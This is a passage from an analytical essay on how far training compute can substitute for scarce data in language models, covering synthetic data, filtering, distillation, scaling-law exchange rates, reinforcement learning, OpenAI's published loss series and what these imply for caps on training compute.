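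*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) gives the main argument against relying on mixtures of real and synthetic data. It proves, for a simplified type of model, that some harm persists unless the synthetic share shrinks toward zero, and that the harm is generally greater for larger models when the synthetic data differs significantly from the real data. However, it compares datasets with the same total number of examples, so every synthetic example replaces a real one. A developer who has run out of new real text is instead choosing between adding synthetic text and repeating text already used.

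Kang and colleagues found no sign of collapse with rewritten pages, but the higher losses from textbook-style text resembled what the theory predicts. They tested only one generation of synthetic data, so their results do not rule out damage that builds up over several generations.

In the height example, accumulation avoids collapse, but the estimate is still less accurate than the one from the 1,000 real people alone, because the invented people add no information about the population. Rewritten pages can therefore replace data only if they are useful for some other reason.

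Some of the gain may come from knowledge that the generator, Llama 3.1, passes to the student from its own training on far more than 200 million tokens. Kim and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gain, since a student five times as large benefited more from the same generator. Yu and Xiong's experiments also count against this explanation. When they removed the reward for faithfulness, which left the generator free to add knowledge from its own training, the value of the text fell from the equivalent of 34.1 billion fresh tokens to 13.8 billion.

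The other possibility is that students normally miss some of what a text contains, and a second wording helps them learn more of it. In that case, compute would really be replacing data. To tell the two possibilities apart, someone would have to train both the generator and the student on the same limited text. Kim's group considered this too expensive because a generator needs a lot of training before it can follow instructions.

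### Data with an automatic check

Some tasks have a source of information outside any model. The rules of chess determine who has won, a proof checker accepts or rejects each step of a proof, and a test suite shows whether a program gives the right outputs. A model can make many attempts at such a task, and a checker can keep the successful ones. These are better than the model's usual output, so training on them can improve the model without new human examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in a similar way, by playing against itself with only the rules.

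The compute this takes depends on the model's success rate. A model that solves one problem in ten needs ten attempts on average for each correct solution, and a model that solves one in a thousand needs a thousand. If the model never succeeds, more compute produces no correct solutions. As the model improves, it begins to solve problems that were too hard for it, and the developer can move on to harder ones. The amount of human text therefore does not limit this data in the same way that it limits rewritten pages.

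Computed data can help a learner even though a calculation cannot create information that was not already in its inputs. The rules of chess, in a sense, already determine the best move in every position, but a learner with limited compute cannot work it out, and an example spares it the search. In a simpler case, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers instantly, while recovering them from the product is hard, so it can produce worked examples of factoring with little compute. Kim's group suggests a similar reason for putting the original document after its rewritten versions: reconstructing a detailed text from simpler ones is harder than simplifying it.

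Imperfect checks help less. In *Spend Wisely* (2025), models trained on their own solutions to mathematics problems, filtered by a reward model that had been trained to judge answers. Performance improved at first and then declined when each round used the same amount of synthetic data. It improved more steadily when the amount grew from round to round, although it still declined somewhat after very long training. A formal proof checker is much harder to fool than a reward model, but a software test suite may miss errors, and a check of the final answer lets through faulty reasoning that happens to reach it. Checks of this kind cannot supply facts such as the date a treaty was signed, so compute can replace far more data in mathematics and programming than in history.

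### Better text and lower compute

In filtering, a program scores each page of existing text and discards the low scorers, so that the developer spends training compute on the rest. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimated how much compute this and other improvements in data collection have saved. They trained models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12.0, and better models and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

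The two kinds of improvement were largely independent. Adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores, so together they would reduce the compute needed about 44-fold. The quantity of text probably contributed little to the gain from data, because even the 2019 collection had 9 billion tokens. A compute-optimal model trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP has about 290 million parameters and needs only about 6 billion tokens.

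Patel and Han warn against applying the result to the largest models. Poor text wastes a small model's limited capacity, but a large model may learn something from it. They also think better model designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, which an experiment with small models cannot show. They did not test synthetic data. Because loss is not comparable across different training texts, they used ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. These tests made the results noisier and may favour recent filters, some of which select text that has improved models' performance in earlier experiments.

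### The best filter depends on compute

A strict filter leaves less data, so a long training run has to repeat it more often. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) showed that the best filter therefore depends on the length of training. They trained models to match images with captions, and applied a popular filter that keeps about 10% of a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs. When training covered 128 million examples, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. Beyond 450 million examples, when the model had seen each selected pair about 35 times, training on the unfiltered pool worked better.

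They explain the reversal by giving each example's value a half-life. An example from the best group is worth more at first, but its value falls with every repetition until an unseen example from a worse group is worth more. With another scoring method, the shortest runs did best with the top 10% to 20% of pairs, and the longest with the top 40%.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, developed a scaling law for language models that includes both quality and repetition. They sorted web pages into six groups by quality and added up the information a model would gain from each:

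I = Σ f × M × log K × (1 − e^(−λR/log K))

For each group, f is the information per token, M the number of unique tokens and R the average number of repeats. K is the total number of training tokens, and λ depends on the size of the model. The predicted loss is proportional to I^−0.044. The group fitted the law to 27 runs with models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. It then predicted the results of larger runs and new mixtures, up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion tokens, with an average error of 0.15%. (Its "loss" comes from results on five tests, not from predictions of ordinary text.)

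The best mixture it found for a 2.5-billion-parameter model draws half of its tokens from the top 5% of pages and almost all the rest from the next 15%. This repeats the best pages about ten times and the next group about three times. Selecting pages more strictly than this can hurt performance, as an 850-million-parameter model trained on the best pages 16 times ended with a higher loss than one trained on them 10 times and on more of the other pages.

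Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, 2026) went further and removed the filter. They compared 670 million tokens of unfiltered Common Crawl text with five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. On each version, they trained models of increasing size for longer and longer, and tuned the weight decay for each model. At low compute, the unfiltered text gave the worst results. For models with at least 330 million parameters, it eventually gave the best results, with a lowest loss of 3.37. A model with 15 million parameters did better with four of the five filters than with no filter, however long it trained.

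Mohri and colleagues tested how much bad data a model could tolerate by adding documents with shuffled words to the training data. A large enough model did better with these documents than without them, probably because the words that occur together still carry information about the subject. The team expects false statements to be more harmful, since a model trained on many statements that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn that claim. In a small sample of web pages about exam questions, however, far more pages supported the correct answer than contradicted it.

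So compute can also replace *good* data, by making poorer text useful, but it may take an enormous amount. For collections of up to 10 billion tokens, Mohri's group found how much training compute it takes for models trained on unfiltered text to overtake those trained on text selected by one widely used filter. Extrapolating to the 240 trillion tokens in their full collection gives around 10³⁰ FLOP. The largest known training runs, by the estimate they cite, have used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 2,000 times less. The figure is at most a rough guide, because the extrapolation covers a 24,000-fold increase in text and, at four epochs, one of their assumptions, implies a model with about 170 trillion parameters.

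Other experiments also favour looser filters, but not always unfiltered text. In *Introspective X Training* (2026), models trained only on the highest-quality group of text began to get worse at about 10²¹ FLOP, and adding lower-quality text labelled by quality improved them. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), one pass over unfiltered text was better than 32 passes over strictly filtered text, but a moderate filter would probably have been better than either. Models that use only some of their parameters on each token overfitted faster than ordinary models, so Mohri's results for ordinary models may not apply to them.

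By contrast, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that, for German text, repeated passes over a dense, high-quality selection were better than new text from a random sample, and that the advantage grew with model size. This does not refute the other results, because a good selection loses its advantage only after enough repetition. The best filter therefore depends on how much good text remains and how much worse the rest is, as well as on compute.

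### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation, which can compress an ensemble into one model, also works with a stronger model as the teacher. The student learns more from each token because it is trained on the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token, instead of only on which token came next. After "She poured a cup of", for example, the text may continue with "tea", but the teacher also gives "coffee" a much higher probability than "gravel".

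Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured the benefit of distillation with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They found that the student's loss depends on its own size, the number of tokens it learns from and the teacher's loss. How the teacher reached that loss makes no difference. A better teacher usually helps, but if the teacher is too strong for the student to imitate well, the student ends up worse than it would with a weaker teacher.

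When a teacher model already exists and the number of tokens is modest, distillation gives a lower loss than ordinary training. With enough tokens or compute, ordinary training reaches the same loss. The compute needed for this rises with the size of the student model.

The comparison changes if the developer also has to train the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues divide the compute into three parts: training the student, running the teacher to obtain its probabilities, and training the teacher. In an invented example, training a 1-billion-parameter student on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Running an 8-billion-parameter teacher on those tokens takes another 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and training that teacher on 160 billion tokens takes 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. The total is 68 times the compute for training the student alone.

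Ordinary training always gave a lower loss than distillation for the same total compute when that total included the teacher's training. Distillation saves compute only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, such as teaching several students or serving customers.

In these experiments, the teacher and the student trained on different parts of the same text collection, so a student trained on 20 billion tokens also benefits indirectly from the teacher's 160 billion. The student's low loss therefore doesn't show that compute has replaced data. Distilling an ensemble trained only on the student's own text avoids this problem.

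Distillation became a political dispute in 2026, over claims that Chinese companies had trained models on the output of American ones. A company that uses a competitor's public service generally receives only the finished text, without the full probabilities, so its model learns less from each token than Busbridge's student models did. But the company doesn't have to repeat the teacher's training or collect the teacher's data, so its own training compute may be a small part of the compute behind its model. The share depends on how much of the model's progress came from the teacher's output, which outsiders can't work out from the size of the training run.

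### Whether to count the compute behind the data

Kim and colleagues' rewriting experiment shows how much the answer matters. The table compares rewriting with giving the same student more original text. It assumes 16 epochs for that alternative and calculates the student's compute from the group's training settings. It leaves out the compute for processing the original pages, which is small if the generator processes each page only once. It also assumes that the generator was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the figure for Meta's earlier 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

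| Compute included | Shuffled versions, gain 1.48 | Exchange rate | Versions kept together, gain 1.64 | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2.7 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 12 |
| Also writing 32 versions of each document | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 10 | 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 19 |
| Also training the generator | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 84,000 | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 76,000 |

All three totals are correct, but they measure different things. The first measures the length of the student's training run. The second is useful to a developer who can already use the generator and wants to know how much compute it would take to manage with a third less text. The third is the compute needed to start from nothing, but it assigns all of the generator's training to one small student. If a thousand other projects use the same generator, there is no obvious way to divide that compute among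 them. Starting from nothing would also take the generator's 15 trillion tokens, so the third total can't measure an exchange of compute for data.

An exchange rate should include the compute used to write the text, because without it the student would not have the text. Writing a token takes 2 operations per parameter of the generator, and training on it takes 6 per parameter of the student. In Kang's experiments, a 7-billion-parameter generator wrote a third of the tokens. For a 1-billion-parameter student, this adds about 78% to the training compute and reduces the speed-up from 5–10 times to about 3–6 times. In Yu and Xiong's experiments, making the data took 27% of the total compute for the 400-million-parameter student and 19% for the 1.1-billion-parameter student.

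The share falls because the student grows while the generator stays the same size. For rewritten pages, the share would be tiny in the largest training runs. An 8-billion-parameter generator could write 10 trillion tokens with 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 0.03% of a run of 5 × 10²⁶. Including the generator's own training would add another 0.14%.

Automatically checked data can reverse these proportions. If a model writes its own solutions and one in a hundred passes the check, each token kept takes about 200 operations per parameter to produce, compared with 6 to train on it once. Counting only the training compute would therefore miss the 97% of the total used to make the data.

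## Whether the rate holds for larger models, other tasks and later years

The exchange rates so far come from small language models, which researchers trained with the methods of the time and compared by loss. Applying these rates to today's largest models, or to other kinds of training, is a long extrapolation.

### From small experiments to the largest runs

Most studies of scarce data used models with at most about 2 billion parameters and at most a few billion unique tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues did a larger run, using 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP and 25 billion unique tokens. The largest known training runs have used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 54,000 times as much compute. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, the optimal model for that much compute would have 2.3 trillion parameters and train on 36 trillion tokens.

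The law gives the same exchange rate at every scale only because it assumes that the exponents never change. This assumption gets harder to check as models improve and their loss approaches the floor. At 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the predicted loss is 1.864, only 0.047 above the floor. An error of 0.02 in the floor, about 1% of its value, would change that gap by more than 40%. Researchers estimate the floor and the exponents together, so an error in one also distorts the other.

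Laws for repeated data can give similar estimates for small models but very different ones for large models. Suppose a developer has 20 unique tokens per parameter and trains for nine or ten epochs. For a model with 600 million parameters, this is equivalent to training on 4.6 times as much fresh text under Qin and colleagues' law, and 5.3 times as much under Chai and Xiong's. For a model with 2.3 trillion parameters, Chai and Xiong's figure is still 5.3, because their half-value epoch count does not depend on model size. Qin and colleagues' figure falls to 1.14, which would make repetition almost useless.

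Chai and Xiong's version has some direct support, since the best number of epochs stayed near 4 when they increased text and model size together. But the largest model in that test had 1.2 billion parameters, and a model with 2.3 trillion is about 1,900 times as large.

Whether repeated data keeps its value matters more when the cut in data is larger. Halving the data takes only about 26% more compute even if the developer repeats none of it, so repetition can save little. With a quarter of the data, compute might rise by a third if repeated data keeps its value, and more than triple if it doesn't.

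The rate also depends on the starting point. The rates are relative to a compute-optimal run, but Patel and Han write that leading developers over-train their models by up to 100 times. Under the refitted law, a model trained on 100 times the optimal number of tokens per parameter has used 24 times the data and 5.6 times the compute of a compute-optimal model with the same loss. Its developer could halve the data, make the model 17% larger and reach the same loss with 42% less training compute, though the larger model would take more compute to run.

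### Equal loss and equal ability

An exchange rate at equal loss is useful in practice only if models with equal loss are about equally capable. But according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

A language model goes through reinforcement learning after pretraining. It makes many attempts at tasks such as mathematics problems, a program scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the successful ones more likely. The model can learn this way to reason at length, check its work and abandon an approach that isn't working. Pretraining loss doesn't measure these skills, because developers calculate it before reinforcement learning begins.

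Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, has described the same pattern. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool that does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage. According to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), Kaplan argues that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised scores such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, but hardly changed the loss.

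Reinforcement learning may not be the only cause of the speed-up in AI capabilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that developers began to use more of it in the same few months in which models began to write out their reasoning and use more compute for each answer. Capabilities sped up at around that time on three of the four measures Epoch AI examined. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. One possible reason is that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions.

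Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress happens without a change in loss. He used 19 reasoning models with published parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and its base model's loss, adjusted for the tokenizer. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models gained 13.3 points a year, so about half the pace of progress (35% to 75%) did not depend on lower loss. The result was nearly the same whether Ivanov measured loss on web text, code or other text. The sample is small, though, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading companies' closed models.

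The exchange rate between compute and data can still hold when developers add reinforcement learning, as long as it adds the same amount of ability to any two base models with equal loss. The rate would fail if, at equal loss, a large model trained on little text gained more or less from reinforcement learning than a small model trained on a lot. The studies of scarce data don't test this, because they stop at pretraining. There are already signs that models with equal loss can differ in ability. For example, Hernandez and colleagues found that training on repeated text damaged models' ability to copy.

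Reinforcement learning also increases the compute needed to replace data with a larger model. To make up for halving the data, a model must be about 2.5 times as large, so each attempt at a task takes about 2.5 times as much compute. If reinforcement learning originally took as much compute as pretraining, and the larger model needs the same number of attempts, total compute rises by almost 90%, compared with 26% for pretraining alone.

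### When data means interaction

Reinforcement learning can also train a program from scratch, for example to make a simulated robot walk. The data is then a record of the actions the program tried, what happened after each one and how much reward it received. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, measured how far compute can replace such data.

They studied value-based methods, in which a neural network learns to estimate the total future reward of each action. The program stores its experiences and learns from them repeatedly. The number of training updates it makes for each new experience is the updates-to-data ratio, σ. With a higher σ, the program gets more out of each experience, so it needs fewer of them to reach a given reward:

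D(σ) ≈ D_min + (b/σ)^a

D_min is the number of experiences the program needs however often it reuses them, and a and b are constants for the task. The compute is

C(σ) ≈ 10 × N × M(σ) × σ × D(σ)

where N is the number of parameters and M the batch size, the number of stored experiences in each update. The factor is 10 instead of 6 because the method needs additional forward passes.

In an invented example, a task has a data minimum of 100,000 steps, a is 0.5, and the program needs 300,000 steps at one update per step. At four updates per step it needs 200,000, and at sixteen it needs 150,000. If the batch size stays the same, cutting the data by a third takes 2.7 times the compute, and halving it takes 8 times. In practice, the best batch size gets smaller as updates per step increase, which reduces the extra compute.

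This curve has much the same shape as the one for language models when data is scarce. If the best batch size shrinks as σ^−s, eliminating σ from the two formulas gives

C ∝ D × (D − D_min)^(−(1−s)/a)

so compute rises without limit as the data approaches the minimum. The Chinchilla law behaves in the same way. Close to its data minimum, compute is proportional to (D − D_min)^(−1/α), and halving the distance to the minimum takes about 7 times the compute.

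With plentiful data, the shape of the trade-off between data and compute depends on the task. In the Chinchilla law, training on more data than the compute-optimal amount always raises the compute needed to reach a given loss. In Rybkin's formulas, this happens only if a is greater than 1 − s, meaning that the need for data rises steeply as σ falls. Otherwise, more data always saves compute. Rybkin and colleagues found a σ below which compute stopped falling in many environments.

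These experiments compare programs by the reward they earn, so the results don't depend on how closely loss tracks ability. They cover 12 tasks in three collections of simulations, each with a different algorithm. On one collection, a curve fitted without the runs that used the most data or the most compute predicted those runs well. But the models were small, and D_min is extrapolated from a limited range of σ, so the doubt about the data minimum for language models applies to it too.

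The frontier also depends on tuning. A high σ makes the network overfit the stored experiences and gradually lose its ability to learn from new ones. Rybkin's group counteracted this with smaller batches and lower learning rates. Kim and colleagues similarly had to strengthen weight decay before larger language models could benefit from repeated text.

Rybkin's group kept the network size fixed, so extra compute could only go into more updates. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (Fu, Rybkin and colleagues, 2025) also varied the network's width, from 256 to 4,096, and fitted rules for dividing compute between size and updates. Language model developers face a similar choice between adding parameters and training for more epochs.

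However, while larger language models overfit a fixed text after fewer epochs, larger networks in Fu's experiments consistently made smaller errors on experiences held out of training. The networks that got worse with large batches were the small ones, because a value-based network learns partly from its own estimates of future reward, and a small network's estimates are poor. Fu and colleagues checked this by training a second network on the first one's estimates. When the first network was small, the second made large errors on held-out experiences, whatever its own size.

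Both settings have a minimum amount of data, and the compute needed rises as the data approaches that minimum, but the rates from one setting don't carry over to the other. Rybkin's rates also don't apply directly to models such as o3, because developers mostly use other reinforcement-learning algorithms for language models. Good problems with checkable answers may be the scarce data for these models, since the model produces its own attempts.

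### How better methods move the curve

Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given loss with less compute or less data. In September 2026 the AI company Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* that it had matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading Chinese base model, with about 50 times less compute. By the refitted Chinchilla law, halving the loss above the floor with unchanged methods takes 49 times the compute, which is about the same factor as Magic's reported gain.

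An improvement like this doesn't necessarily change the exchange rate. If a new method lowers the constants A and B but not the exponents, the compute-optimal amount of data and the data minimum shrink by the same factor, and halving the data still takes 26% more compute. If the exponents change, the rate changes too. With both at 0.40, halving the data would take 31% more compute, and the data minimum would be 18% of the optimum instead of 14%.

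Some methods do seem to change the exponents, so their advantage grows with the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that training methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their experiments removing important innovations from small models accounted for less than a factor of 10. They then compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the older LSTM at several scales, and found that the transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases. By extrapolating this advantage to larger runs and adding estimates from other studies, they accounted for a factor of 6,930.

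When an efficiency gain depends on scale, its measured size varies with the amount of compute used to test it. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new methods appear 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company uses the new methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the old methods can match the result with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so at that scale the new methods are only 2.5 times as efficient. Davidson expects the difference to be small in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before compute has grown much.

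Methods and compute are therefore not fully separate inputs. An exchange rate measured with small models may not include the benefits of a method that helps mainly at large scale, and the method that performs best in small experiments may not be the best for a large run.

### A sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

Outsiders had little information about how loss was changing at the leading companies until November 2026, when Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The figures give the log-perplexity, another name for loss, of 13 base models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out code from OpenAI's codebase. Pachocki also argued for using loss as a shared measure that could inform safety standards.

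Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis by the independent evaluator METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second. According to Techkoll, other ways of fitting the trend give factors between 4 and 10.

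If training methods stay the same and compute grows steadily, scaling laws like Chinchilla's predict that the loss falls more and more slowly, because each tenfold increase in compute lowers it by less than the one before. Starting from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the refitted Chinchilla law predicts a fall of 0.016 for ten times the compute and 0.011 for the next factor of ten. These amounts can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, because the law describes a different kind of text and older methods. But since any law of this type predicts a slowdown, the acceleration must come from a change in how OpenAI trains its models or in what the test measures.

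**Better methods.** Magic's result shows that changes in method alone can help as much as increasing compute more than tenfold. Better selection of training text, the main source of progress in Patel and Han's small experiments, could also have contributed. But OpenAI has not published enough about its methods for outsiders to estimate how much they contributed.

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) treats as the leading explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then caught up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, which the company called Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The base model of GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have followed five or six months later, which leaves enough time for a very large training run of three or four months. On this account, OpenAI fixed the problems it had been having with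 large runs, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements and used computing capacity it already had. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but criticizes METR for leaving it out.

The earlier part of the series is consistent with this. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. The larger GPT-4.5, released between them, had a lower loss, similar to that of the much later GPT-5.5. Since OpenAI could reach a low loss with a large model but returned to higher losses for its main products, it probably chose smaller or cheaper models for a while. If so, the long period with little improvement in loss reflects OpenAI's choices more than the limits of its methods.

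The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the test. One concern is that developers now train their models on more code, which would improve predictions of code more than of other text. In Ivanov's open models, losses on code and on other text were strongly correlated, which counts against a large effect of this kind. OpenAI's private code may be a special case, however, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

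The tokenizer may be another problem. OpenAI switched to one with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. If each new token covers 10% more text on average, a model that predicts the text equally well has a 10% higher loss per token. Without a correction, the figures would understate progress before 2026 and overstate the later acceleration. The switch could not explain the steep fall after February 2026, because OpenAI made it well before then.

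Anthropic's loss series, which Kaplan published on 4 December and METR added to its analysis, offers a partial check. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years before. That difference supports the idea that a delay at OpenAI accounts for part of its sharp break. Anthropic used different test data, so the two companies' losses are not directly comparable, but the apparent speed-up at both makes it less likely that OpenAI's break is purely an artefact.

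The acceleration does not appear in two general measures of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index. In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for example for reasoning. Progress in this skill could have raised scores while OpenAI's loss was almost flat, and lower loss could have replaced it as a source of progress later. This hypothesis fits the comparison of GPT-4o and o3, but a flaw in the loss test would also explain why the acceleration is missing from the indexes.

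### What a loss series can't separate

Many combinations of causes can produce the same fall in loss, even when the test is sound. The table shows four ways to reduce the loss above the floor by a fifth, calculated from the refitted Chinchilla law for a model that starts at the compute-optimal point.

| Change | Compute | Fresh tokens | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| More of both inputs, in the optimal split | 3.5 times | 1.8 times | 1.9 times |
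| Larger model, same text | 4.1 times | Same | 4.1 times |
| Same model, more text | 4.2 times | 4.2 times | Same |
| Better method, with A and B each a fifth lower | Same | Same | Same |

OpenAI's chart gives only a date and a loss for each model, so all four rows would look identical on it. The published data therefore isn't enough to separate the effects of compute, data and better methods, or to calculate an exchange rate between compute and data.

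Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. That chart would show how much of the fall came without additional compute, but it would not separate the effect of better methods from that of more text. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to publish the size of each model and the number of unique and repeated tokens, and train models with the old methods on the new text. Davidson's test of new methods at the old scale would also show how much of the methods' benefit depends on compute.

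## What the curves imply for a cap on compute alone

A developer who faces a cap on training compute may try to get round it by using more of something else. The argument that such caps fail for this reason, or convertibility argument for short, has four premises:

1. A model's ability depends on several inputs, among them compute, text and training methods.
2. A developer who is short of the capped input can make up for it with more of another.
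3. The developer can afford the exchange.
4. The developer can get enough of the other input.

If all four are true, a cap on one input puts no limit on ability.

The premise that ability has several inputs is hardly in doubt. The Chinchilla law has one term for model size and one for tokens, better methods shrink both, and reinforcement learning adds ability that the loss doesn't show. Whether the other premises hold depends on what the developer uses in place of compute. The conclusion also requires the substitute to make up for all of the missing compute. If better text makes up for only part of it, the cap still reduces ability, though by less than its size suggests.

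### More text of the same kind

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. By the refitted Chinchilla law, the best use of that much compute is to train a model with 96 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens, which would reach a loss of 1.960. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the largest known, would reach 1.864.

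Now suppose the developer has ten times as much text of the same kind. A model trained on all of it within the cap can have only 9.6 billion parameters, and its loss is 2.010. With four times the original text, the loss is 1.977. The developer does best to leave the extra text unused, because 10²⁴ FLOP is the least compute that can reach a loss of 1.960, at the bottom of the equal-loss curve. So adding ordinary text cannot make up for the missing compute, and premise 2 is false for this kind of data.

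This finding has firmer support than the data minimum, because Hoffmann and colleagues observed the optimum directly at nine compute budgets. The cap in the example is also only 1.7 times the compute DeepMind used for Chinchilla, so applying the law to it requires little extrapolation.

### Better text and better methods

Better text helps more because it shifts the whole equal-loss curve. If it has the same effect as multiplying compute by 12, a 10²⁴ FLOP run on better text matches a 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP run on ordinary text. The table uses the refitted law to apply several such factors to the same cap.

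| Run of 10²⁴ FLOP | Loss | Compute-optimal run with the same loss, ordinary text and methods |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the optimal number of tokens | 2.010 | 1.8 × 10²³ |
| Four times the optimal number of tokens | 1.977 | 5.2 × 10²³ |
| Optimal split | 1.960 | 10²⁴ |
| Better text, worth a factor of 12 | 1.909 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Better text and methods, worth a factor of 44 | 1.890 | 4.4 × 10²⁵ |
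| Any improvement worth a factor of 500 | 1.864 | 5 × 10²⁶ |

Patel and Han got the factors of 12 and 44 from runs of only 10¹⁹ FLOP, so these rows illustrate the arithmetic and don't predict what a developer would achieve.

The developer probably has enough compute to select better text and enough text to select from. Scoring web pages with a small model takes little compute compared with training a large one. A cap also reduces the amount of text a developer needs. The compute-optimal run at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs 36 trillion tokens, about 20 times as many as the run at 10²⁴, so a capped developer who starts from the same collection can be about 20 times as selective. In the filtering experiments, strict filters worked best at low compute. But once the developer has selected the best text in the collection, further improvement has to come from another source.

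Developers without a cap can use the same improvements. With text worth a factor of 12, the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would reach a loss of 1.847, and the capped developer would still need 500 times as much compute to match it. The cap therefore keeps that developer behind the others, but it doesn't hold ability at the level regulators had in mind when they chose the number.

How soon a cap on compute goes out of date depends on the pace of research. Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an estimate that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. At that pace, a developer capped at 10²⁴ FLOP could do after two and a half years what took 10²⁵ FLOP when the cap came into force, and after seven years what took 5 × 10²⁶. Magic's reported 50-fold gain over a leading Chinese model suggests that this could happen sooner. It could also happen later, because Gundlach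 and colleagues found that much of the past gain came from methods whose advantage grows with compute, and a developer limited to 10²⁴ FLOP would get less out of such methods.

Distillation offers another way around the cap if the cap counts only the student's training run. Busbridge and colleagues found that the advantage disappears when the teacher's training is counted too. But counting both runs doesn't address teachers that already exist. The MIRI draft would not stop people from using models whose weights are already public, but it would prohibit training them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

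Even within that limit, a model with 100 billion active parameters could make and learn from about 12 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each. This assumes that writing a token and training on it takes 8 operations per parameter.

### Whether developers can keep finding better methods

A cap on the size of a training run doesn't stop research, because researchers can test many ideas on small models. A hundred thousand experiments the size of Patel and Han's together take as much compute as one run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Labour for this research is also becoming cheaper. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about summer 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI.

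A regulator could respond by limiting research compute as well. That raises a similar question about substitution, which is whether more or better research labour can make up for fewer experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this using spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, based on how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages.

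One model gives an elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute of 2.58, which means that each can easily replace the other. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company uses six times as much compute per researcher. The other model assumes that useful experiments must grow with the largest AI models. It gives an elasticity of about zero, so no number of extra researchers can make up for missing experiments.

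We can't tell from the data which of the two models is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. In the second model, the number of experiments is research compute divided by training compute, so this assumption makes it constant. They acknowledge that this could make the second model's estimate badly wrong.

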